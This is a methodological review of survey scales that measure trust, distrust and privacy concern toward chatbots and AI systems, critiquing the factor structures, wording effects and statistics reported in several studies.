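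Some researchers have since scored the scale by reversing the five distrust items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averaging all 12 items. Others have calculated separate scores for trust and distrust. Many have also replaced "the system" with "the AI" without testing the scale again.

### Four videos

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale in a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. The final sample was 1,485 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person watched two of four short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly (a mouse is smaller than an elephant), while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5000. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one approached a crossing,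 apparently without slowing down for a pedestrian.

After each video, participants completed the 12 items, which gave 2,970 sets of answers.

| Video | Average trust | Average distrust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 | 6.88 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 | 6.81 |
| Car, safe driving | 4.10 | 2.90 | 7.00 |
| Car, unsafe driving | 2.06 | 4.95 | 7.01 |

Whether the system behaved well or badly accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in trust and 41 per cent in distrust. For the chatbot, trust differed by about two standard deviations between good and bad behaviour. However, almost any sensible question would distinguish a chatbot that can count from one that can't. The experiment does not show whether the scale could distinguish a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 90 per cent of the time, which is closer to the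 choice people face.

Cronbach's alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items.

### Two factors where Jian and colleagues proposed one

Scharowski and colleagues required a model to have a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least .95, an RMSEA below .06 and an SRMR of no more than .08. SRMR is roughly the average gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. The single-factor model fitted badly and missed all three thresholds, with a CFI of .887, an RMSEA of .157 and an SRMR of .085. Using separate factors for trust and distrust raised CFI to .952 and lowered RMSEA to .103 and SRMR to .051. This two-factor model met the CFI and SRMR thresholds, but its RMSEA was still far too high for the fit to be called good.

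The loadings show where the single factor went wrong. The distrust items are reversed here, so all loadings are positive.

| Item | Loading, one factor | Loading, two factors |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI is reliable" | .96 | .96 (trust) |
| "I am confident in the AI" | .95 | .95 (trust) |
| "I can trust the AI" | .95 | .95 (trust) |
| "The AI is dependable" | .94 | .95 (trust) |
| "The AI provides security" | .83 | .83 (trust) |
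| "I am wary of the AI" | .75 | .82 (distrust) |
| "The AI has integrity" | .74 | .75 (trust) |
| "The AI's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome" | .69 | .80 (distrust) |
| "I am suspicious of the AI's intent, action or outputs" | .66 | .82 (distrust) |
| "The AI is deceptive" | .59 | .74 (distrust) |
| "I am familiar with the AI" | .49 | .49 (trust) |
| "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner" | .48 | .68 (distrust) |

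The loadings of the trust items hardly change between the two models, so the single factor was essentially trust. The one-factor model predicts a correlation of only .28 (.59 × .48) between "deceptive" and "underhanded", while the two-factor model predicts .50. People who call a machine deceptive also tend to call it underhanded, more than their level of trust alone would predict.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two factors using written scenarios about self-driving cars, a shopping assistant and other applications. They still averaged all 12 items into one score, reasoning that the high alpha suggested the items measured a similar construct. But alpha can also be high when a scale measures two things, as Cortina's examples show.

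*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, also reports results for the Trust Scale for the AI Context. Hoffman and colleagues assembled its eight items from older scales for research on explainable AI, which tries to make the reasons for a system's outputs understandable. The scale did better than the automation scale on most counts. One factor was enough to describe the responses (CFI .986, SRMR .021, RMSEA .073), alpha was .95, and the system's behaviour accounted for 50 per cent of the variance in the score. Scores also correlated at .93 with those on the automation scale's trust items, so the two measure nearly the same thing.

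Its single factor also fitted well for each video separately, apart from a high RMSEA for the accurate chatbot. The automation scale's two-factor model reached the CFI cutoff for only one of the four videos, even after the researchers removed the items about being wary and familiar. They treated these separate fits as a sign of measurement invariance, but fitting each video separately cannot show whether the intercepts differ. They might differ because an item such as "The AI provides security" suits a car better than a chatbot that answers trivia. Until someone tests the intercepts, it is unclear how much of the gap in trust between the good chatbot (4.57) and the good car (4.10) is real.

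The newer scale can't be used to determine whether distrust is a separate attitude, because it has only one negatively worded item, "I am wary of the AI", and one item cannot form a factor.

### Can someone trust and distrust the same chatbot?

Scharowski and colleagues think trust and distrust should be measured separately. They draw on Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), who argued that trust and distrust between people can each be high or low. Someone new to chatbots may have little of either. Someone who has seen a chatbot write good poems and invent scientific references may have a lot of both, and will use it for poetry while checking every reference. A single score would hide these differences. A low trust score could come from suspicion or unfamiliarity, and a company or regulator would respond to those quite differently.

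Their data give this reading some support. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, or about −.77 after correction for unreliability, which is well short of −1. That correlation partly reflects the difference between good and bad systems. Among people who watched the same video, the reported averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −.46, or roughly −.55 after correction. People's trust and distrust scores were clearly not exact opposites, though some of the weakness in the correlation may come from scores crowding at the bottom of the scale, as trust scores did after the bad videos.

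Average trust and distrust scores add up to between 6.8 and 7.0 for each of the four videos, so whatever lowered trust raised distrust by almost the same amount. If the two scores were exact opposites, they would add up to 8. The shortfall of about one point reflects only people's reluctance to accuse a machine of deceit, which is a difference in intercepts.

Participants also had no reason to feel both attitudes at once, because each system behaved either well or badly throughout the experiment. The poetry example does not require two dimensions, because two questions about trust, one for each task, would record a person's high trust in a chatbot for poems and low trust in it for references.

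### The case for a wording effect

The five distrust items are also the five negatively worded ones, which offers a more mundane explanation. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, had themselves warned that reversed items can form a separate factor when people agree with both kinds of statement. They cite research by Schmitt and Stults in which careless answers from 10 per cent of respondents distorted a scale's factor structure.

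For example, suppose trust and distrust are exact opposites, and two items correlate at .50 if they point the same way and at −.50 if they point in opposite ways. Suppose also that one respondent in ten gives the same answer to every item, and that this group's answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's. Within this group, all items correlate perfectly. In the whole sample, the correlation between items that point the same way becomes .9 × .50 + .1, or .55, and the correlation between opposite items becomes .9 × −.50 + .1, or −.35. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides −.35 by .55, which gives an apparent correlation of −.64 between trust and distrust, although the true correlation is −1.

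In this example, the −.77 from the experiment would appear if about 6 per cent of respondents were careless. The −.55 among people who watched the same video would require about 13 per cent. That seems too many for this sample, in which everyone passed two checks that told them which answer to choose, although people can pass such checks and still skim. Milder habits, such as a tendency to agree with statements in general, have the same effect, and people with these habits would pass any attention check.

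Scharowski and colleagues also cite participants' emotions as evidence that trust and distrust are two attitudes with different emotional roots. Positive feelings after the video correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. But a tendency to give high ratings to everything would produce the same pattern, because it pushes all four correlations upwards, which strengthens the positive ones and weakens the negative ones.

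They acknowledge that wording could explain the two factors, but argue that theory supports separating trust from distrust. Researchers had no such theory for scales of usability and website design, where similar factors appeared. The theory justifies looking for two attitudes, but it is a weak reason to conclude that these 12 items measure them, because both explanations predict the same result.

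A third possibility is that the factors are competence and ill will, since most of the trust items concern performance, while the distrust items concern deceit and harm. A chatbot that ranks 50 above 5000 is plainly unreliable, but few people would call it cunning. This distinction is close to the one Mayer and colleagues drew in 1995 between ability and benevolence.

The evidence from two items is mixed. "The AI has integrity" is about honesty, so it should group with "deceptive" if content determines the grouping. In the 2024 exploratory analysis, it instead loaded at .84 on the trust factor and below .20 on the other, as the wording explanation predicts. "I am wary of the AI" is negative, so it should group strongly with the distrust items if wording determines the grouping. But it loaded almost equally on both factors (.46 and .42), and McGrath and colleagues found the same split in their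 sample. Wording probably accounts for part of the second factor, but I would not expect it to account for all of it.

### A test that would separate them

The automation scale confounds attitude with wording because all its distrust items are worded negatively and all its trust items positively. A better questionnaire would measure both trust and distrust with positively and negatively worded items.

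| | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I am confident in the AI" | "I have little confidence in the AI" |
| Distrust | "The AI is straight with me" | "The AI is deceptive" |

The items will group by row if distrust is a separate attitude, and by column if the wording is responsible. In the first case, "straight with me" will group with "deceptive" once one of them is reversed. A model with factors for both attitude and wording could estimate how much each contributes. Ruling out the competence explanation as well would require statements about both performance and intentions in each row.

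A second experiment could test whether trust and distrust can coexist by showing people a video of a chatbot that writes a fine poem and then invents a reference. If people can hold both attitudes at once, their average trust and distrust scores should add up to clearly more than the 7 points seen for all four existing videos. Their distrust scores should also help predict whether they check the chatbot's next answer, even after accounting for their trust scores.

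### What newer scales count as trust

Three newer instruments avoid the problem of reversed items by measuring slightly different things. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) uses pairs of opposite adjectives. Yankouskaya and colleagues ask what users expect of the language model they use most. McGrath and colleagues shorten the automation scale to three items.

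| Scale | Items | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 27 adjective pairs | The AI seems competent and honest (cognitive trust) or caring and friendly (affective trust) |
| Yankouskaya and colleagues | 8 statements, rated 0 to 10 | The user expects accuracy, privacy, fairness, safety and similar qualities |
| McGrath and colleagues | 3 statements, rated 1 to 7 | The user is confident in the AI |

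Cognitive trust rests on judgements about what a system can do, while affective trust rests on an emotional response to it. Shang and colleagues measure cognitive trust with 18 word pairs, such as "incompetent–competent", and affective trust with nine, such as "apathetic–empathetic". They developed the scale with 151 people, who each rated two imaginary agents. The two factors correlated at .78, so they overlap heavily. When 44 people read dialogues that ChatGPT had written for a lonely user, the warmer chatbot scored .95 points higher on affective trust, but also .80 points higher on cognitive trust.

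A later experiment with 168 people varied warmth and competence separately. Warmth raised overall trust when the chatbot seemed incompetent but made little difference otherwise. This is better evidence for the distinction than the factor analysis, whose reported confirmatory model was probably not tested on fresh data. That model has 494 degrees of freedom, which fits the original 33 pairs rather than the final 27, and its RMSEA matches the 302 ratings from the development survey rather than the 88 from the new one.

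Adjective pairs give respondents no statement to agree with. But they also assume that trust and distrust are opposites, which Scharowski and colleagues reject, since nobody can mark a chatbot as both honest and dishonest. Shang and colleagues dropped "malicious–benevolent" and "harmful–well-intentioned" because these did not belong clearly to either factor, so the scale barely measures the fears behind the automation scale's distrust items. "Rude–cordial" may not measure trust at all, since people can find a chatbot charming and still not rely on it.

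Yankouskaya and colleagues set out to measure perceived trustworthiness, which they distinguish from willingness to rely on a system. Yet every item begins "I trust my primary LLM will" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and ends with an expectation, such as giving accurate information or handling personal data securely. Respondents may well be reporting trust in Lee and See's sense, and the repeated opening could make their answers more alike.

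Among 752 British users, the eight items had an alpha of .90 and roughly fitted one factor (CFI .96, RMSEA .09), after the researchers apparently allowed three pairs of items to share error. The overall score does not show that users gave 7.9 out of 10 for performing well across topics but only 5.9 for keeping personal data secure. The sample included only people who used a model almost daily or relied on one significantly, so these figures do not describe the public.

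The short automation scale keeps only three items, which ask whether respondents are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. McGrath and colleagues chose these items partly because they correlated strongly with the full scale and with intention to use the system. The scale is short enough for researchers to measure trust repeatedly during a task. In a study of 182 people, ratings of a good assistant and a bad one differed by 2.1 standard deviations on the short scale and 1.6 on the full scale.

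Scores on the questionnaire also fell when the assistant had hidden that companies paid for its top recommendations, although none of the items mentions integrity. But the user in that scenario also ended up with an unnecessarily expensive phone plan, so respondents could have marked the assistant down for bad advice without giving much thought to its honesty.

An alpha of .97 from three items implies an average correlation of about .92 between them, so using the short form is close to asking one question three times. The form contains no distrust items, so a low score could reflect either suspicion or unfamiliarity. It also overlaps heavily with intention, which McGrath and colleagues measured with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In their last study, the short trust score and six other variables together explained 88 per cent of the variance in intention,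 and trust was the only strong predictor, so the trust and intention items may measure much the same thing.

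## Privacy concern: a study of finance chatbots

Trust items and intention items are often so alike that researchers measure one attitude twice. Questionnaires on privacy concern instead treat several attitudes as one. Researchers have used them to ask whether the law protects consumers, whether companies should publish clear policies and whether a particular chatbot makes people uneasy, but the answers are only loosely related.

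### From types of people to types of worry

Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, defined information privacy in 1967 as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. He later used opinion polls to divide the public into three categories. In a 2003 version, people responded to three statements: that consumers have lost all control over how companies use their information, that most businesses handle it properly, and that existing laws and practices protect consumers reasonably well. People who agreed with the first and rejected the other two were "fundamentalists" (26 per cent of Americans). Those who rejected the first and agreed with the other two were "unconcerned" (10 per cent), and everyone else was a "pragmatist" (64 per cent).

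The pragmatists are a leftover category, covering six of the eight possible patterns of answers to three agree-or-disagree statements. One of the six is agreement with all three, so a person who agrees with every statement regardless of its content would be classed as a pragmatist. Two of the statements measure trust in businesses and laws more than worry about privacy. Woodruff and colleagues, in *Would a Privacy Fundamentalist Sell Their DNA for $1000* (2014), found no correlation between Westin's categories and what people said they would do in specific situations.

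Smith, Milberg and Burke replaced categories with scores in their Concern for Information Privacy scale (1996), which has 15 items about how organisations handle data. Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal adapted many of those items for the ten-item Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale (2004).

| Scale | Dimension | Typical item |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Collection | "It usually bothers me when companies ask me for personal information" |
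| 1996 | Unauthorised secondary use | A statement that companies should never sell personal information to other companies |
| 1996 | Improper access | A statement that companies should do more to keep unauthorised people out |
| 1996 | Errors | A statement that companies should double-check their records |
| 2004 | Control | "Consumer control of personal information lies at the heart of consumer privacy" |
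| 2004 | Awareness | "A good consumer online privacy policy should have a clear and conspicuous disclosure" |
| 2004 | Collection | "It bothers me to give personal information to so many online companies" |

Malhotra and colleagues regarded privacy concern as a judgement of fairness. They argued that people find data collection fair when they have control over it and know what will happen to the data. This is a reasonable theory of why people object to data collection, but it produces some odd measures of concern, because someone who has never worried about personal data can still agree that a good privacy policy should be clear.

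### What failed in the 2004 scale

*Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (Groß, 2020) tested the ten items on British adults from Prolific, using a main sample of 379 and a validation sample of 433. The three-factor model that the scale's designers intended fitted better than models with one or two factors, but its fit was still poor, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of .92 and an RMSEA of .10. The items for control and awareness also had alphas below .70.

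Two items caused many of the problems. One is the statement that online privacy "is invaded when control is lost or unwillingly reduced" through a marketing transaction. The other is the statement that it is very important to the respondent to be "aware and knowledgeable" about how companies will use personal information. The control factor accounted for only 17 per cent of the variance in the first item, and the awareness factor for 20 per cent in the second. Both items were also more closely related to the collection items than the model allowed. Each item combines two ideas, so a person who agrees with only one of them has no accurate way to answer.

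Groß dropped both items. Morton had excluded the same two in 2013 after an exploratory analysis of 353 people's answers, so the problem with them was probably not specific to one sample. *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales* (Gross, 2023, the same author under a different spelling) compares the original and shortened versions using a method designed for ordered answer categories. RMSEA fell from .14 to .07 in the main sample and from .12 to .05 in the validation sample, which was not used to choose the items.

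Groß improved the fit by dropping two items, but this left beliefs and concerns in separate subscales. He classed four of the ten original items as statements of belief and six as statements of concern, and both of the items he dropped were statements of concern. In the eight-item version, control and awareness consist entirely of beliefs, and all four remaining statements of concern belong to collection. The two kinds of statement have little in common. In the main sample, the overall "privacy concern" factor accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in awareness but only 12 per cent in collection.

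The meaning of a high score therefore depends on how researchers calculate it. The overall factor mostly reflects how firmly people believe that companies should be open about data, whereas a plain average of the eight items mostly reflects how much data collection bothers them, because people differ much more on the collection items. Nearly everyone agrees with the awareness items, which averaged 6.64 out of 7. Researchers who want to identify worried people would probably do better with the four collection items alone, which had an alpha of .91.

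Some flaws affect the whole scale. The original ten items use the loaded word "privacy" four times, and agreement always counts as concern, so a habit of agreeing raises the score. Buchanan and colleagues published another scale in 2007 that asks about concrete online risks. Both scales are supposed to measure privacy concern, but Groß notes that the concern score on the 2007 scale correlated at only .246 with the total score on the 2004 scale, so the two share about 6 per cent of their variance.

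### Two imaginary bank chatbots

Ng, Coopamootoo and colleagues (2020) measured trust, privacy concern and intention to use a chatbot in a single study, *Simulating the Effects of Social Presence on Trust, Privacy Concerns*, two years before the release of ChatGPT. They recruited 410 people in Britain through Prolific and had each of them read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of a bank's chatbot, without using a real one.

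Both descriptions presented the chatbot as a financial expert run by a reputable bank that the reader already used. It could analyse transactions and work out how much to save. Both descriptions promised encryption, accuracy and user control. One chatbot was called XRO23 and the other Emma. Emma was also polite, used the customer's preferred name and responded to feelings with remarks such as "You're doing great, carry on".

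The researchers took their trust and intention items from a chatbot questionnaire by Nordheim, whose trust items came partly from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's automation scale. The privacy items came from a chatbot study by Ischen and colleagues, who had adapted two older scales. Each of the researchers' own scales had five items, answered from 1 to 7.

| Scale | Two of its five items | Cronbach's alpha |
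|---|---|---|
| Trust | "I trust this chatbot"; "I am suspicious of this chatbot" (reversed) | .887 |
| Privacy concern | "I am concerned these chatbots are collecting too much personal information"; "I am concerned about submitting personal information to chatbot" | .915 |
| Usage intention | "I plan to use chatbots like this in the future"; "I will recommend others to use chatbots" | .962 |

The scales are reliable, but their items don't all refer to the same chatbots. The trust items are about "this chatbot", most of the privacy items are about "these chatbots", and one of the intention items is about chatbots in general. One privacy item is "It bothers me when these chatbots ask me for this much personal information", but neither chatbot had asked the participants for any information, so they could only answer based on their general view of giving data to chatbots.

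Emma did seem more human than XRO23. A fourth scale, from 5 to 35, measured social presence, the feeling of being in contact with a person. The median score was 16 for Emma and 10 for XRO23. Trust and privacy concern did not differ significantly between the two groups. The privacy result is unsurprising because the two descriptions made the same promises about data and most of the privacy items were not about the chatbot described.

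People who perceived more social presence trusted the chatbot more and worried less about privacy. Ng and colleagues describe this as an influence of social presence, but their experiment is evidence against this. Trust rose by .348 points for each point of social presence, so if social presence caused the rise, Emma's six-point advantage in social presence should have raised trust by about two points on the same scale from 5 to 35. The experiment did not find this increase. Something else about Emma may have lowered trust by the same amount, but it is more likely that people who already liked chatbots gave favourable answers to everything.

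### Why privacy concern did not predict intention

Ng and colleagues predicted intention from trust, social presence and privacy concern, which together explained 55 per cent of its variance. The coefficients were .792 for trust and .247 for social presence, while privacy concern had no significant effect (p = .72). These coefficients are in scale points, so they are not comparable with the standardised paths in other studies. Trust and social presence correlated at about .43, so standardised coefficients of that size would have explained about 86 per cent of the variance, not 55.

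The regression tests only whether privacy concern makes a difference among people who trust the chatbot equally, so it does not show that concern has no effect on whether people would use a finance chatbot. Suppose concern affects intention only by lowering trust, and that trust correlates at −.60 with concern and .70 with intention. Concern then correlates at −.42 with intention, but its coefficient is zero once trust is in the model. Ng and colleagues do not report the correlation between concern and intention, so their result is compatible with a substantial effect through trust.

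*The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence* (Li, Luximon and Zhang, 2023) included this indirect route, from privacy concern through trust, in its model. The researchers showed 103 people videos of a patient consulting a chatbot that directs patients to a suitable doctor. The path from privacy concern to trust was −.273, and the paths from trust were .675 to willingness to disclose information and .190 to intention to keep using the chatbot. Multiplying the paths gives an indirect effect of concern of −.18 on disclosure but only −.05 on continued use. If concern does affect trust, and trust affects disclosure and use, then privacy concern affects what people would tell the chatbot more than whether they would keep using it.

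### Concern, perceived privacy and disclosure

Participants in the finance study also reported which of nine kinds of data they would be comfortable disclosing. They were more willing to give their account number and sort code (p < .001 for each) and details of their regular payments (p = .018) to XRO23 than to the other chatbot. The first two differences remain significant after correcting for testing nine items. The privacy concern scores, however, did not differ between the two chatbots.

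A similar list of 12 tasks gave weaker results. People were more comfortable linking their bank account to Emma (p = .042), although they were less willing to give Emma the account number. None of the three significant differences on this list would remain significant after correction for 12 tests, and the difference in comfort with linking an account is probably due to chance.

Researchers have at least four different attributes to choose from when they write a privacy item.

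| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| General concern | "I'm concerned that online companies are collecting too much personal information about me" |
| Concern about one system | "I am concerned with the security of sensitive information when I use ChatGPT" |
| Perceived privacy | "I can count on ChatGPT technology to protect my privacy" |
| Willingness to disclose | Choosing "account number" from a list of data one would give the chatbot |

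A person can have any combination of high or low privacy concern and high or low perceived privacy. Someone with high concern about companies collecting data may install a chatbot that runs entirely on a laptop, consider it private and tell it everything. Another person may perceive a chatbot as not private, assuming that a company's employees read every message, but have little concern about it. A researcher who treated perceived privacy as the reverse of concern would misclassify both people.

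Distinguishing concern from trust is also useful in experiments. Zarifis, Kawalek and Azadegan (2020), in *Evaluating If Trust and Personal Information Privacy Concerns Are Barriers*, took two groups of about 220 British residents through the purchase of health insurance. AI was visible at every step for one group and not for the other. Trust was significantly lower in the group that could see the AI, and privacy concern was higher, but not significantly. Visible AI may affect trust more than concern, but a significant result and a non-significant one do not show that the two effects differ.

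### The privacy calculus and the privacy paradox

People often say they care about privacy and then disclose personal details for a small benefit. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. A common explanation is the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose information when they judge that the benefits outweigh the risks.

For example, suppose a calm user rates the risk of telling a chatbot something personal at 1, and a worried user rates it at 4. If a quick answer about a rash is worth 5 to each of them, both will describe the rash. If advice about a debt is worth only 3, only the calm user will mention the debt. A researcher who studied only disclosures about rashes would find no relation between concern and disclosure, even though both users took their concern into account.

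The theory is hard to disprove if researchers measure only disclosure, because they can explain any disclosure afterwards by saying that the benefits must have outweighed the risks. People also have to guess at the risks. For *It's a Fair Game, or Is It?* (2024), researchers interviewed 19 users of chatbots based on large language models, who described trade-offs between privacy and usefulness. But many misunderstood how the systems handled their data, so they could have misjudged these trade-offs even if they weighed them carefully.

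*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (2001) offers some evidence of a paradox. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt asked people about their privacy preferences and then had them shop with an animated sales chatbot called Luci. Many participants readily answered its personal questions, including people who had expressed strong concern about privacy. *Trust No Bot* (2024), an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations, found personally identifying information in 48 per cent of translation requests. Nobody asked those users how concerned they were about privacy, so they may have been careless or they may not have been worried.

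Jin (2026), in *In ChatGPT-Powered Virtual Influencers We (Dis)Trust?*, reports a privacy paradox among 467 American ChatGPT users. Among those who had gained most from AI as shoppers, people who worried more about privacy saw more benefits in ChatGPT. But Jin did not measure whether participants disclosed personal information, and finding a technology both useful and worrying is not a paradox.

Measurement error explains part of the paradox. Groß points out that researchers can hardly expect concern to match behaviour if they have not really measured it. Random error also weakens correlations, so unreliable scales can make a weak relation look even weaker, though they cannot make a strong one disappear.

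A better explanation is that researchers compare a general worry with specific acts, as Daniel Solove argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). A person's view of data collection by companies covers thousands of situations, whereas a decision to show a chatbot a payslip concerns one document, one company and one purpose. Ajzen and Fishbein's rule for intentions also applies, since an attitude predicts an act well only when the questions about both are equally specific.

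Dienlin and Trepte tested this explanation on 595 people in *Is the Privacy Paradox a Relic of the Past?* (2015). General privacy concern was not directly related to what people disclosed on social networks, such as a phone number or religious views. People's attitudes to disclosing such information were related to what they disclosed, partly through their intentions. The study relied on self-reports, and its closely matched questions may have made people's answers more alike. It is still good evidence that much of the paradox comes from the choice of questions.

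General privacy concern is still related to behavior. Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar's *Online Privacy Concerns and Privacy Management* (2017) combined 166 studies and found that more concerned people shared somewhat less information and took more steps to protect themselves. One would expect the average effect to be small, because a broad attitude is only one influence on each decision.

### Where researchers put the privacy items

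Many chatbot surveys have no separate privacy scale, or have one but also include privacy items in other scales. In *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) translated a questionnaire that treats privacy as part of usability, meaning how easy and satisfying a chatbot is to use. Jin included privacy protection in a trust scale, and Zhang and colleagues included a statement of privacy concern in the ethics scale of their 2025 survey of Chinese students.

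| Study | Scale that contains the item | Item | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | Trust in ChatGPT | "I can count on ChatGPT technology to protect my privacy" | Perceived privacy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ethics of AI | "I am very concerned about privacy and information security issues when using GenAI" | Concern |
| Ma and colleagues | Usability | "I believe the chatbot informs me of any possible privacy issues" | A belief that the chatbot gives warnings |
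| Ng and colleagues | Privacy concern | "I am concerned that unauthorised people may access my personal information" | Concern |

Other surveys combine the constructs more thoroughly. A seven-country survey of emotional support from chatbots merges trust and privacy into one score, and a 47-country survey of trust in AI counts willingness to share information as part of trust.

Including a privacy item in a trust scale affects the correlation between privacy concern and trust. Suppose a trust scale has four items that correlate with one another at .50. Three are unrelated to privacy concern, but the fourth is about privacy protection and correlates with concern at −.60. The total trust score will then correlate with concern at −.19. In a sample the size of Jin's, this would be highly significant, but it would only show that people who worry about privacy doubt that the chatbot protects it.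 A researcher could misread it as evidence that privacy concern undermines trust.

The same item can also hide an effect. If worry about privacy keeps people from using a chatbot, a trust scale that includes privacy protection will already reflect some of that worry. When a researcher enters trust and concern into the same regression, the model attributes part of concern's effect to trust, and the coefficient for concern shrinks. Merging trust and privacy into one score hides more, because the researcher can no longer examine the correlation between them.

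Jin's trust scale includes the statement that one can count on ChatGPT to protect one's privacy, while her concern scale includes "I have doubts about how well my privacy is protected when I use ChatGPT". These statements are nearly opposites, so the two scales should correlate negatively, but they correlated at +.486.

Trust and privacy concern correlated at .486, perhaps because heavy users both trust ChatGPT and have more reason to worry about it. The correlation may also come from respondents answering different questions in a similar way. Jin measured the need to belong, with statements such as "I do not like being alone", and it correlated at .495 with trust and .472 with privacy concern. A dislike of being alone has no obvious connection to worry about data security. If similar answering produced the .472 correlation, it could also have produced nearly all of the .486, and the true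 relation between trust and concern could be close to zero or even negative.

The same problem appears in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which has a separate three-item scale for perceived privacy risk. They conclude that perceived risk reduces trust in AI, but the path coefficient they report is positive (+.356). The sign is unlikely to be a misprint, because each of the three risk items also correlated positively with trust, at .25 to .33. Students who saw more privacy risk trusted AI more, or at least agreed more with both sets of statements.

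The privacy item in their ethics scale complicates this. It correlated at .37 with trust in AI but only .22 with perceived privacy risk, the scale it most resembles in content. The ethics scale also predicted a favourable attitude to AI, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to students' understanding of ethical principles. Part of that result comes from students who said they were very concerned about privacy, so it can't be attributed to ethical understanding alone.

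The usability item in the table is ambiguous in a different way, because a chatbot that constantly warns people about privacy would score well on it and might also make them more worried. Ma and colleagues left this item out of their factor analysis because it is the only one on its dimension, so their 438 chatbot ratings do not show whether privacy belongs with usability.

### Training, memory and inference

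Nearly all the recent privacy items from Jin, from Zhang and colleagues, and from Ma and colleagues could have been about an online shop. None mentions training on conversations, a chatbot's memory of earlier chats or its ability to infer things about the user. The older dimensions cover these topics only in part.

| What a chatbot service may do | Closest older dimension | What the older items miss |
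|---|---|---|
| Train new models on conversations | Unauthorised secondary use | The user may have agreed without noticing, and it is difficult to remove data from a trained model |
| Remember earlier conversations | Collection | The user may find the memory helpful |
| Infer personal traits from what someone writes | None | The user never disclosed the information |

King and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), found that six leading American developers all appeared to use people's chats for training by default. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models guess traits such as income and location from people's Reddit comments, and the best model was right about 85 per cent of the time. Someone who avoids telling a chatbot where they live could still reveal it by complaining about a particular road junction.

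A scale for chatbots would need separate items for each of these concerns, such as "I worry that the company will train its AI on what I write" and "I worry that the chatbot could work out things I have not told it". Combining them into a single score may not work, since a person could be glad that a chatbot remembers a medical condition and still object to a company training on it. Many people also do not know what their chatbot does with conversations, so a "don't know" option would keep their guesses out of the score.

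Some services let users switch off training on their conversations, so researchers could compare answers to the training item with an equally specific act. If people who say they worry about training are no more likely than others to have switched it off, even when they know the setting exists, that would be much better evidence of a privacy paradox than comparing general concern with chatbot use.

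## A trust scale built for generative AI in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues developed the Human-AI Trust Scale simultaneously in China and the United States, then tested how comparable the scores were between the two countries. They wanted to measure emotional bonds as well as judgements of performance, because people hold long conversations with generative AI and some come to treat it as a companion.

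### From 72 statements to 22

Sun and colleagues adapted 63 statements from six older scales, some about machines, including Jian, Bisantz and Drury's automation scale, and others about trust between people. Nine more statements came from two focus groups and interviews with 12 people. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, so concerns more common among older users may not have come up.

The researchers translated the English items into Chinese and back into English to check for errors. Back-translation is better at detecting wrong words than changes of tone. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) rejected it when they prepared a Polish version of an AI attitude scale, because a literal translation can match the original when translated back and still fail to convey the meaning.

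In the exploratory survey, 1,546 adults (759 Chinese and 787 American) rated the statements. Parallel analysis supported either four or five factors, and Sun and colleagues chose four because that solution was simpler and easier to interpret. They dropped items that loaded weakly or on more than one factor, then cut near-duplicates until the scale had its planned length of 22 items. They tested this structure in a confirmatory survey of 1,426 new people (700 Chinese and 726 American). The model fitted well, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of .956 and an RMSEA of .055.

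| Factor | Number of items | Sample items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend"; "I feel that the AI is a part of me" | .942 |
| Competence trust | 6 | "The AI is reliable"; "I can trust the information presented to me by AI" | .862 |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" | .812 |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "The AI is deceptive"; "It is risky to interact with AI" | .890 |

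Some of the published statistics are too favourable. Sun and colleagues report a reliability of .969 for benevolence and integrity, using omega, which allows loadings to differ. The five loadings imply only about .81. All 22 items together give .969, so the calculation apparently carried items over from one factor to the next. The same error raised the average variance extracted from .46 to .589. The lower value falls short of the usual minimum of .50, so these five items have rather little in common.

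The wording of these items may be the reason. Several treat the chatbot as a friend or colleague, such as the expectation that it "would not criticize me in front of other people", which few users have had reason to consider. The item about confiding in AI without it telling others measures perceived privacy. None of the five items concerns telling the truth, whereas integrity in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* means truthfulness and non-deception, so scales that share the label can measure different beliefs. Merging benevolence with integrity is still reasonable, since *The persuasive power of large language models* reports a correlation of .966 between them on another AI trust scale.

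Affective trust is closer to attachment than to a willingness to be vulnerable. One item, "I like using AI for chatting to relax", describes a way of using AI, so people who turn to chatbots for emotional support were bound to score higher on it.

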